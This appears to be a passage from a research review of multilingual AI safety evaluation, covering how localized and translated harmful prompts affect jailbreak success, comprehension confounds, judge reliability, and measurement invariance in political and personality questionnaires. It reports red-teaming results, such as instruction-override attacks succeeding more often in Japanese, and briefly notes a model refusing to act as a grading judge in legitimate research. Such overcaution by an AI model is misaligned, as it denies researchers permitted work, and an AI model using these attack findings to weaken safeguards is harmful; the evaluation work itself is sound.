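retained signal = (*t* · *e*) / (*e* · *e*) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A value of 100% means the full English signal is present, and a negative value means the activity points the opposite way. In the reported middle layer, almost every combination of model and language retained less than 10%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localized ones. Localization had no consistent effect. It weakened the signal in Hausa and Twi, for instance, but slightly strengthened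 it for Amharic in Qwen2.5.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would begin a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. It averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones. These averages are weak evidence about the effect of the setting, because a refusal rate near zero can hardly fall further. The models did not necessarily give harmful answers the other 99% of the time, because the measure misses refusals in unexpected words, and many answers were repetitive, garbled or in the wrong language.

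### Why the averages disagree

In TukaBench, localization raised attack success by 5 points on average, but in MSafeTemp it lowered attack success for most models. The choice of models must explain some of this difference, since localization in MSafeTemp made prompts more effective against the smaller Apertus model and less effective against the larger one. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were tested in both TukaBench and ROK-FORTRESS, with opposite results. In English, TukaBench's African setting raised attack success from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and from 0% to 12% for DeepSeek V3.2, while ROK-FORTRESS's Korean setting lowered both models' harm scores.

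The amount of rewriting fits the results better:

| Study | What localization changed | Average effect on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People replaced names, places and institutions | Harm score down about 4 points |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | A model replaced the harmful phrase | Lower in 5 of 7 models |
| Kim and colleagues, templates | People put local names into fixed sentences | Up 0.6 points |
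| Akinode and colleagues | People rewrote prompts and added local references | Up 5.2 points |
| Choi, Lim and Kim | A model rewrote prompts around local news and laws | Up 9.3 points |
| Kim and colleagues, full method | Same | Up 10.8 points |

Attack success fell or barely changed when the researchers kept the request and replaced only the references, but it rose by 5 to 11 points when they rewrote the prompt with more local material. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from the added material or the changes to the request, not from the setting alone. The Llama result in English shows that extra detail doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards, so it may still matter that the detail is local. Six comparisons with different languages, judges and types of harm aren't enough to establish whether it does.

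How much the localization changed matters more than whether people or programs did it, since both appear at the top and the bottom of the table. Automatic localization is probably biased, though, because a language model can only suggest local groups and events that it knows about, and the models under test may know them too. The name of a notorious extremist group, for example, could make a request easier to refuse. A person from the region can choose something more obscure. Native or fluent speakers who checked a sample of MSafeTemp's prompts rated their cultural fit at 4.46 out of 5, but a group or event can fit the culture well and still make it obvious that a request is harmful.

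Localization can also change how serious the request is. MSafeTemp gives every version the harm label of its English original, but acknowledges that a local extremist group or slur may make a prompt more severe than its label indicates, which would give models more reason to refuse it. In TukaBench, localization sometimes seems to make the request milder. One original prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version asks what tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan national exams, which a journalist or an exam official might also want to know. If a model refuses the first and answers the second, the reason may be that the second request is milder rather than that it is set in Uganda.

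## Failures to understand a prompt and errors in grading the answer

A score can be misleading even when the translation keeps a harmful request's meaning and the setting suits the reader. The model may misunderstand the prompt and give a useless answer that counts as harmless, or the judge may misread the answer.

### Two denominators for attack success

Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts in English, understands them all, refuses 80 and complies with 20. In a second language, it understands only 50, refuses 40 of those, complies with 10, and deflects the 50 it doesn't understand. Its attack success rate falls from 20% to 10% only because it deflects more often. In both languages, it complies with one in five of the prompts it understands.

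In a third language, the model understands 40 prompts and complies with 14 of them. That is 14% of all prompts, which is lower than in English, but 35% of the understood ones, which is much higher. The two rates are related:

attack success (all prompts) = share of prompts understood × attack success (understood prompts)

For the third language, 0.40 × 35% = 14%. The equation assumes that the model never gives a harmful answer to a prompt it has misunderstood.

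The percentage of all prompts that get harmful answers shows how often people who type these requests today would get harmful help. Counting only the prompts the model understood gives a better measure of its safeguards, and of what could happen once a later version understands the language better. The understood prompts may be the simpler ones, so the fairest comparison between languages uses only prompts the model understood in both.

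The choice matters more for small models than for newer commercial ones, which gave almost no invalid answers on MultiJail. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models on harmful requests that included a web page's address. When they fetched the page, the four smallest models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, mainly because they had not understood some of the requests in those languages. For four commercial models, the rate rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the other languages.

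Akinode and colleagues found more deflections in African languages than in English even on harmless prompts, so caution about harm is not the only reason for useless answers.

### Low refusal and weak comprehension in Yoruba

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension directly. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful English prompts about Nigeria, covering hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes. A native speaker translated them into Nigerian Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba. All three versions keep the Nigerian setting, so the setting can't explain differences between them.

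Two native speakers per language then read a sample of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language. They marked separately whether each answer was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | Refused, English → Yoruba | Harmful, English → Yoruba | Understood, English → Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
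| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |

Judged by attack success alone, Qwen3-32B looks almost perfectly safe in Yoruba, but it refused only 1% of the prompts and understood only 8%. Some of the models' answers repeated the prompt word for word or were stock phrases about something else. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Qwen3-32B understood 87% of the prompts and its attack success rate was 28%, twice its English rate. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer in Yoruba than in English and less safe in Pidgin, where its attack success rate was 46%. Poor comprehension explains the low attack success rates in Yoruba much better than good safeguards do.

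Dividing the harmful share by the understood share does not reliably correct for this. It gives Qwen3-32B about 13% in both English and Yoruba, and Aya-101 almost 90% in both, but Qwen3-32B's Yoruba figure is based on roughly one harmful answer and ten understood prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, the division gives 11 ÷ 8, or about 138%, which is impossible for a share of understood prompts. The annotators scored harm and comprehension separately, and they must have counted some answers as harmful that did not show the model had understood the prompt. An answer that repeats a prompt containing a slur might be an example.

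The annotators also probably counted many short refusals as failures to understand the prompt. They judged that GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English prompts but 72% of the Yoruba ones, and it refused 47% of the English prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused even more often and still scored 98%, perhaps because its refusals discussed the request. Dividing attack success rates by these scores would therefore exaggerate GPT-4o mini's attack success in English. A usable denominator requires testing comprehension of each prompt separately instead of inferring it from the answer.

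The GPT-4o mini result is still the clearest sign of weaker safeguards in Yoruba. The model understood most of the prompts, almost never refused and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood the prompts well, refused often and gave few harmful answers.

A model that fails to refuse a harmful prompt may still have recognised the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Strengthening a harm signal derived from high-resource languages restored refusals in many of these languages, which suggests that in those cases the models had recognised the harm but not acted on it.

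### Role-play attacks in Bengali and Hindi

Misunderstanding can also raise the refusal rate. Al Sahili and colleagues tested two small models on 90 adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful request inside a longer framing such as a role-play. Qwen2.5-7B refused 18.9% of them in English, 60.0% in Bengali and 58.9% in Hindi. Llama-3.1-8B refused 28.9% in English and 56.7% in Bengali, but its increase to 32.2% in Hindi was not statistically significant.

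Bad translation could explain this if it changed the requests. Gemma-3-12B, which also judged the answers, compared the translated prompts with the originals and rated 99.7% as keeping their intent, but that figure is probably too high. In another check, Gemma-3-12B labelled each version of the prompts from four safety sets as harmful or benign without seeing the other versions. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 6.7% benign in translation. Some of these are its own errors, since it disagreed with the original labels on 11.3% of the English prompts.

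Al Sahili and colleagues' explanation is that the models follow long role-play less competently outside English. They base this on the answers that were not refusals, which averaged 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English with both models, but 51 for Llama and 55 for Qwen in the other languages. A model that loses track of the story might notice only the harmful request inside it and refuse, or it might write something too vague to help a criminal. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing the models on harmless Bengali role-play prompts of the same length would show whether they can follow such prompts in that language.

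A limit on answer length accounts for some of the drop in harmfulness. The researchers cut off every answer at 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many scripts need more tokens than English for the same content, so the limit truncated more of the non-English answers. If Bengali took three times as many tokens as English, a Bengali answer could fit only a third of the content. A harmful answer that stops early gives less detail and gets a lower score.

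The limit can't explain the rise in refusals, because models usually refuse in the first few sentences. If anything, it makes the measured increases in harmfulness too small. On the direct requests in StrongREJECT, Llama's score rose from 1.5 in English to 8.0 in Turkish despite the limit. Qwen's score fell from 6.5 in English to 1.4 in Bengali, which may be partly due to truncation.

### Judging the original, a back-translation or by hand

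Grading an answer in its original language avoids translation errors, but the judge may not be proficient in that language. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o and a native speaker each scored 400 answers per language from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese ones and 78% of the Hindi ones. Agreement was no lower in Chinese or Hindi than in English after correcting for chance and accounting for the size of each disagreement. The study has no such human check for its four lower-resource languages.

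Judges can also be less reliable when a model answers in the wrong language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on factual correctness with human verdicts. The two matched on 81.5% of answers in the requested language, 74.3% of answers in another language and 70.2% of answers that mixed languages.

A safety-trained judge may refuse to grade. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as their judge in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, but the model refused more than half the time, so they used GPT-4.1.

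Translating answers into English before grading them lets researchers use a judge that others have already validated in English, but it adds the translator's mistakes. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used Meta's translation system this way for eight languages. Native speakers checked 100 translated answers from each language and found that 99% were accurate for Hindi, between 91% and 95% for Danish, Portuguese, Spanish, Greek and Chinese, and only 74% for Irish and Tagalog.

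Hawkins and colleagues argue that these mistakes seldom matter, because a reader can usually tell from a rough translation whether the model complied. That is reasonable for a plain refusal or a list of instructions, but less convincing for an answer that opens with a warning and then gives partial help, or for a garbled answer that the translator turns into fluent English. They don't report how many verdicts changed in the quarter of Irish and Tagalog answers that were translated inaccurately.

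*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compares verdicts on original and back-translated answers in lower-resource languages. The two verdicts agreed in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the language and experiment. Where agreement was lowest, the choice between grading the original and grading the back-translation could easily affect results more than the difference between two languages. Without human labels, we can't tell which verdict was right when the two disagreed.

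Human annotators can recognise irony, local references and incoherent text, but they also disagree. In a study by Samway and colleagues, two people scored 100 answers from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to 56% of the answers and were within one point of each other on 95%. A benchmark usually has different annotators for each language, so a strict Korean annotator could make a model look less safe in Korean. Human labels are still the best available check on a judge, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never evaluated their judge.

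### The joint test by government AI institutes

In the run-up to February 2025, government AI institutes compared an automatic judge with native speakers in ten languages. Singapore led the exercise, and the other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full results.

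The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 for jailbreaking, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using human translators, machine translation or both. Some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, had only part of the set. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), which appear in the results as A and B with no indication of which is which.

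A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers then labelled the same answers, and their labels decided the final score. On average, 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Other languages generally scored slightly lower than English, and scores were lowest for jailbreaking. In Japanese, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English.

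The judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or lower in the other four languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, identified Telugu and Farsi as languages with less training data. But Japanese has far more than either, so scarce data can't be the only cause.

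The Japanese results also show that the judge was too lenient. Of 800 answers about privacy, intellectual property and crime, the reviewers found 111 unacceptable and the judge only 52. The judge never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. Relying on the judge alone would have put the unacceptable share at 6.5% instead of 13.9%.

Across languages, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Both models refused an English prompt for instructions on running a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission. Given the Telugu version, one of them listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, which the judge cited as its reason for accepting the answer.

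The judge also had trouble recognizing refusals. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so most of their disagreements were probably about refusals. Farsi answers often explained the problem before declining, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start. Automatically measured refusal rates could therefore be too low in languages where a blunt "no" is impolite.

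Reviewers also found that some misunderstandings counted as safe behaviour. A French prompt told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so its answer was acceptable. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. The Telugu reviewer thought the safest answer would often have been that the model did not understand the language, but the models rarely gave that answer.

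Some scores reported for one language were partly based on answers in another. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Another answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin.

The reviewers also faulted some translations. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. The Telugu version of one set came from an English translation of Japanese prompts, so it could contain mistakes from both translations. The Cantonese team, judging by Canadian law, pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a copyright violation.

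The human labels also have weaknesses. Reviewers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their labels towards the judge's. The Farsi and Telugu labels each came from one person. Four Korean reviewers disagreed substantially in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. The rest, up to a fifth, could come from reviewers applying different standards, as when the French reviewer rejected an answer about disabling copyright protection and the English reviewer accepted a similar one.

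## Values and political questionnaires in translation

The Political Compass is an online questionnaire that scores people from −10 to +10 on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models several translations of the questionnaire. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 in English, well to the left, and −0.9 in French, close to the centre.

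One explanation is that GPT-3.5 has a different political slant in French, perhaps because its French training text does. Another is that the French questions differ in meaning from the English ones. The model may also use the answer scale differently, for example by choosing "agree" in French where it would choose "strongly agree" in English.

A badly translated answer option can change how people use a scale. *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for international surveys, cites an analysis of health surveys from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Inconsistent translations of "fair" led to different patterns of answers, which made the countries harder to compare.

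*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a study of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires that compared scores on statements expressing a trait with scores on statements expressing its opposite. The two scores had a strong negative correlation in people (−0.69 to −0.82), as expected, but a positive one in models (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. If that tendency is stronger in one language than another, a model's scores will differ between the languages even if its views are the same in both.

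### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if respondents who hold the same underlying view have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group or language. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a standard equation for the answer to a single item:

answer = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the respondent's real position on the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The *loading* λ is how strongly the answer depends on that position, the *intercept* α is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and ε is random noise.

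Suppose a model rates its agreement with the item "The government should reduce income differences" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If ξ is its support for redistribution from 0 to 10, and the English item has α = 1.5 and λ = 0.3, a model with ξ = 5 will answer 1.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.0 on average. A French translation could fail at any of the three levels of invariance.

| Level | What must match across languages | What researchers can then compare |
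|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which trait each item reflects | The structure of the questionnaire, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) as well | Gaps between respondents within each language |
| Scalar | The intercepts (α) as well | Average scores in different languages |

If the translator wrote "pay differences between men and women", the French item would mostly reflect views on gender, and configural invariance would fail.

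Vague French wording might lower λ to 0.1 and raise α to 2.5. The model with ξ = 5 would still answer 3.0, but metric invariance would fail. Two models with positions of 3 and 8 would be 1.5 points apart in English (2.4 and 3.9) and only 0.5 apart in French (2.8 and 3.3).

If the French translation changed "should" to "must", the loading might stay the same while the intercept α fell to 1.0. Every respondent would then answer half a point lower in French without having changed position, and scalar invariance would fail. An item with this fault shows differential item functioning. Full measurement invariance is stricter than scalar invariance because it also requires the noise to match across languages.

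Researchers usually test invariance with *confirmatory factor analysis*, which estimates the loadings and intercepts separately for each group and checks whether they differ. This requires many respondents with varied answers, so it is poorly suited to language models. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 attempts to 77% of the survey questions it answered. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who had five models, tested whether their conclusions held when they changed the translation instead of attempting a factor analysis. Their check is more practical but can't separate ξ from α and λ.

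Sühr and colleagues raise the more basic objection that psychologists calibrate a questionnaire on a human population, so a model's score need not reflect the human trait in any language. On this view, invariance between English and French would not show that the questionnaire measures a model's ideology.

### How survey researchers translate

Survey organisations try to prevent these failures before they collect any data. The usual method is *TRAPD*, named after its five steps, which European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* lists as follows:

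1. Translation: at least two translators independently produce drafts.
2. Review: the translators and a reviewer compare the drafts and agree on a version.
3. Adjudication: an adjudicator, often the reviewer, compares that version with the original and approves it for testing.
4. Pretesting: in many countries, a small group of people answers the questionnaire, and the team corrects what they found confusing.
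5. Documentation: the team keeps the drafts, the comments and the reasons for its decisions.

Comparing two drafts can show a reviewer where a translator has changed the question, as when one translator renders "works for pay" literally and the other writes "works too much". Mohler and colleagues add that discussing the drafts aloud can reveal wording that nobody would use in speech.

According to the European Social Survey's *Translation*, each national team translates the British English original into every language that at least 5% of the population speaks as a first language. An outside company then checks the translations. In its 2017 round, the European Values Study applied all five steps only to new questions. Most questions had appeared in earlier rounds and went straight to review.

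Survey researchers once checked a translation by comparing its back-translation with the original, but Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend this. Behr and Hanke (2019) explain that nobody assesses the translation itself in its own language, and that mistakes in the back-translation can hide real faults or suggest false ones. Back-translation does sometimes catch errors. In one of their examples, the original question mentioned charities' "campaigning" and the back-translation had "election campaigning", which exposed the mistake in the German.

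Back-translation would probably have missed the French "Faux" in the MMLU item about moral wrongs, because a back-translator could reasonably turn "Faux" into "Wrong", which matches the original exactly. It also can't show that a sentence is stiff, or that French readers find an answer option stronger than English readers do.

Language models may also help before translation begins. *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure* (Metheney and Yehle, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to look for parts of 282 English survey questions that would be hard to translate. The models gave useful warnings about concepts that don't exist in the target culture, words with inconsistent meanings and problems of formality. These warnings help a team brief its translators, but this method doesn't check the finished translation.

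Tests of models' values have seldom used anything like TRAPD. An early example, *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022), turned survey questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences and machine-translated them into 13 languages. The models' answers matched human survey answers only weakly. Some of the mismatch may come from the rewording and translation, since the models did not get the same questions as the survey respondents.

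### The Political Compass in English, Spanish and French

The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eighteen count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They sent each statement separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and repeated the questionnaire four times.

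All five models were on the economic left in every language, and all 15 positions except GPT-3.5 in French were on the libertarian side. The average difference between Spanish and English, ignoring direction, was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis.

To see whether the official translations were responsible, the researchers had DeepL translate the English statements into Spanish and French. In the new Spanish version, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official wording. The researchers also reworded all three official versions by translating each into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score moved from its English score, with positive numbers meaning further right. Scores for the reworded versions are compared with those for the reworded English.

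| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, DeepL | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, DeepL | French, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

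Answers to individual statements in the official and DeepL versions were strongly correlated, at 0.946 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. But uniform shifts don't affect a correlation. If the DeepL version made every answer half a step more favourable, the correlation would still be 1, although scalar invariance had failed. Both correlations also pool all 62 statements, and a model probably answers some of them the same way however a translator words them.

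The researchers also randomly resampled the statements to check which differences between languages didn't depend on just a few statements. Thirteen differences held up with the official translations, and 12 of those also held up, in the same direction, with DeepL's. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish. Six other differences held up only with DeepL's translations, including GPT-4o's move to the left in French. Qwen-2.5's economic score was 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official translations, but 1.1 points further right with DeepL's.

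Levy Yeyati and colleagues also report correlations of 0.94 or more between the official and DeepL shifts. Each correlation is based on only five models, including GPT-3.5, whose shifts are unusually large. Without GPT-3.5, the economic correlation falls from 0.94 to about 0.79 for Spanish and from above 0.98 to about 0.85 for French.

Rewording had a larger effect than retranslation. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared, and four of the five models now moved clearly to the left. This was partly because rewording the English statements alone moved four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, more than the average gap between Spanish and English. Translating through German may have changed some meanings, and the researchers collected these answers in a separate session, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Still, a gap between languages means little if rewording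 the English can produce one just as large.

The best evidence that wording alone doesn't explain the differences between languages comes from the social axis in French. GPT-4o scored 2.4, 2.0 and 2.4 points more libertarian than in English on the official, DeepL and reworded versions, and Mistral Large scored 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7 points more libertarian. These shifts could be real differences in stance, or they could come from how the models use the French answer scale, which none of the three versions was designed to test.

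Mistranslation explains little of the gap between Spanish and English. Before looking at any answers, the researchers marked ten statements whose meaning differed between the two official versions. These accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than their 16% share of the questionnaire. Leaving them out reversed none of the differences that had passed the resampling check.

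Changing the language also changed the order of the models. Of the ten pairs, four or five swapped places between English and each of the other languages, depending on the axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average. However, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other on the English economic axis, so almost any change would have reordered them. Three or four swaps per axis occurred with both the official and the DeepL translation.

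The IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test also produced differences between languages, but mostly in different models than the other test did. Only Mistral Large moved to the economic left in Spanish on both tests.

### Fourteen languages and 300 ways of asking

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee et al., 2026) gave the Political Compass to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model, it sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other features, then estimated how much each feature shifted the score. Language often shifted the score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points.

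That figure is a standard deviation across languages. If the scores are normally distributed, two random languages would differ by about 0.6 to 0.9 points on average, close to the average gap between Spanish and English in the other study. French differed more from English in that study, by an average of 1.1 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social axis, even with GPT-3.5 excluded. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different models. Averaging over many prompts should also remove some of the effects of any single wording.

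Debevc and colleagues interpret the shifts as drift in the measurement, not as separate political outlooks for each language. When they told a model to answer as a left-wing libertarian, for instance, its answers in every language stayed closer to that corner of the political compass than to the opposite one. This shows only that language matters less than an instruction to adopt an opposing ideology. A model could do this and still score half a point further left in German. They also found, more helpfully, that Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores about as much as French or German, which counts against explaining the shifts simply by scarce training data.

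Their analysis of the scoring also shows that going from one extreme answer to the other on a single economic statement moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. A mistranslation that reverses the meaning of one economic statement could therefore move a model's score by more than the typical effect of language.

The scoring may also explain GPT-3.5's French result. Agreement is the left-wing answer to half of the economic statements and the right-wing answer to the other half, so a model that gives every statement the same answer gets an economic score near zero. If that answer is always "strongly disagree", the model scores about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.4 on the social axis, which would make it look quite authoritarian. GPT-3.5's move towards zero in French may therefore reflect answers that depended less on the content of the statements,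 rather than more centrist views. Its answers weren't random, though, because those to the two French translations had a correlation of 0.83.

### Personality scales in eight languages

*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collects 21 psychological questionnaires, with 777 questions in 112 subcategories such as extraversion and fear of failure. Microsoft's Azure service translated them from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and two researchers checked a sample. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered every version five times.

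The researchers measured each language's deviation from English as a share of the maximum score:

deviation = average of (score in the language − score in English) / maximum score × 100%

In 43 of the 112 subcategories, scores in other languages deviated from English by between 5% and 20.2%. On a scale that goes up to 5, 5% is a quarter of a point and 20% is one point. The largest deviation was in Arabic, where models scored higher on basing self-worth on God's love. Perfectionism scores were about 9% higher in Japanese and Chinese on one scale, extraversion was 8.2% higher in Russian, and optimism was 6.4% lower in Japanese and 5.8% lower in German.

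The smaller deviations aren't much larger than what an ordinary prompt change produces. To keep models from declining to answer, Xie and colleagues asked them to role-play someone taking a psychological test. In English, that instruction alone raised some scores by an average of 3.3% and lowered others by an average of 2.1%. Each subcategory also had seven chances to cross the 5% line, one for each language. The Arabic result is much too large to dismiss on these grounds.

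Xie and colleagues attribute the differences to the training text in each language and see no need to eliminate them. That is plausible for the Arabic result, since Arabic text may well discuss God more often. But they used only one machine translation per language, so they can't rule out that the Arabic items expressed a stronger or different idea. They could easily have tested this with a second translation of the self-worth scale.

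### Is strict invariance necessary?

Researchers who compare countries disagree about how much invariance they need. Didenko and colleagues list several, including the political scientist Christian Welzel, who consider strict invariance too demanding. One argument is that if nearly everyone in a country gives the highest answer, responses vary so little that an item's loading falls even if people understand the question perfectly. A failed invariance test then doesn't prove that the translation or the concept is at fault. Another argument is that an index can be useful if it predicts other things about a country, even if its items don't fit together equally well everywhere.

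On the other side, Didenko and colleagues cite work by Bart Meuleman and others showing that ignoring violations of invariance distorts conclusions. If α differs between two languages, a comparison of averages will show a gap between groups with identical views, and a larger sample will make that false gap look more certain.

Some of the human surveys used to judge models also fail tests of measurement invariance. Welzel's index of "emancipative values" is built from World Values Survey questions about autonomy, equality, choice and voice. According to Didenko and colleagues, an analysis by Boris Sokolov found that the index lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones, and that only the part about personal choices such as abortion is comparable between countries. Wightman and colleagues cite a study that found that World Values Survey value scales lack even configural and metric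 invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They report better results for the human values questions in the European Social Survey.

A test of models shouldn't be held to a higher standard than the best human surveys meet. But it is harder to justify an index by what it predicts when the subjects are models. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies that compared the values models express with their judgements of actions or their behaviour in a donation task, and most of the correlations were below 0.3.

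Didenko and colleagues propose a weaker standard, under which models should keep the same order even if their scores change. They wrote 224 scenarios with two defensible choices each and tested 20 models on them in English and 11 of those models in Russian. The rankings in the two languages agreed significantly more than chance, although changes of language, topic or role could move scores by more than 20% of the scale. Rankings can agree more than chance and still have many models in a different order. The models' scores may also have been more spread out than those of the five models in the Political Compass study, which would make the order easier to preserve.

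How much invariance a test needs depends on the claim. Saying that one model is further left than another in French doesn't require a comparable English version, but saying that a model is further left in French than in English requires scalar invariance. So does comparing a model's average score with those of respondents in several countries.

### Comparing models with people who answered a faulty translation

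The World Values Survey has interviewed people in nearly 100 countries since 1981, and researchers often use its results to check whether a model reflects a country's views. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) selected 94 of the survey's questions in 21 combinations of country and language. They first asked native speakers to compare the English version of the questions with the versions used in the interviews.

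| Language | What the native speakers noted |
|---|---|
| Hausa | The word for "crime" means terrorism |
| Swahili | The word for "religion", *imani*, doesn't fully imply religion |
| Vietnamese | "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" became "when a mother spends too much time working, the children suffer" |
| Mandarin | One question lacks "long-term care" and another lacks "for a man"; questions about elections and civil war are missing |
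| Shona | Unfamiliar wording that is understandable but "not quite right" |
| Russian | The phrase for "housewife" means something like an owner who is at home |

These notes are individual opinions, and at least one is doubtful. The Russian phrase, *domashnyaya khozyayka*, is an ordinary term for a housewife, though its parts literally mean something else. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that their readers had different ideas of what counted as a significant difference. A team review would probably have settled the Russian case quickly.

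The researchers kept the faulty wording when they questioned the models, because the survey respondents had answered those versions. Suppose 70% of Vietnamese respondents agreed that children suffer when a mother spends *too much* time working, but only 50% would have agreed with a correct translation. A model that reflected Vietnamese opinion perfectly would agree with the correct version 50% of the time, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it was off by 20 points. Giving the model the faulty version avoids that error.

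It doesn't make Vietnam comparable with other countries. If Kenyans answered a correct translation, a gap between the two countries arises partly because their respondents answered different questions. A model that reproduces the gap reproduces the translation error along with any real difference in values.

Comparing a model's own answers in English and Vietnamese involves no human data, so it needs a corrected translation rather than the faulty one. Asking the model both the original and the corrected Vietnamese question would show how much the fault affects its answers, but not how much it affected the survey respondents' answers.

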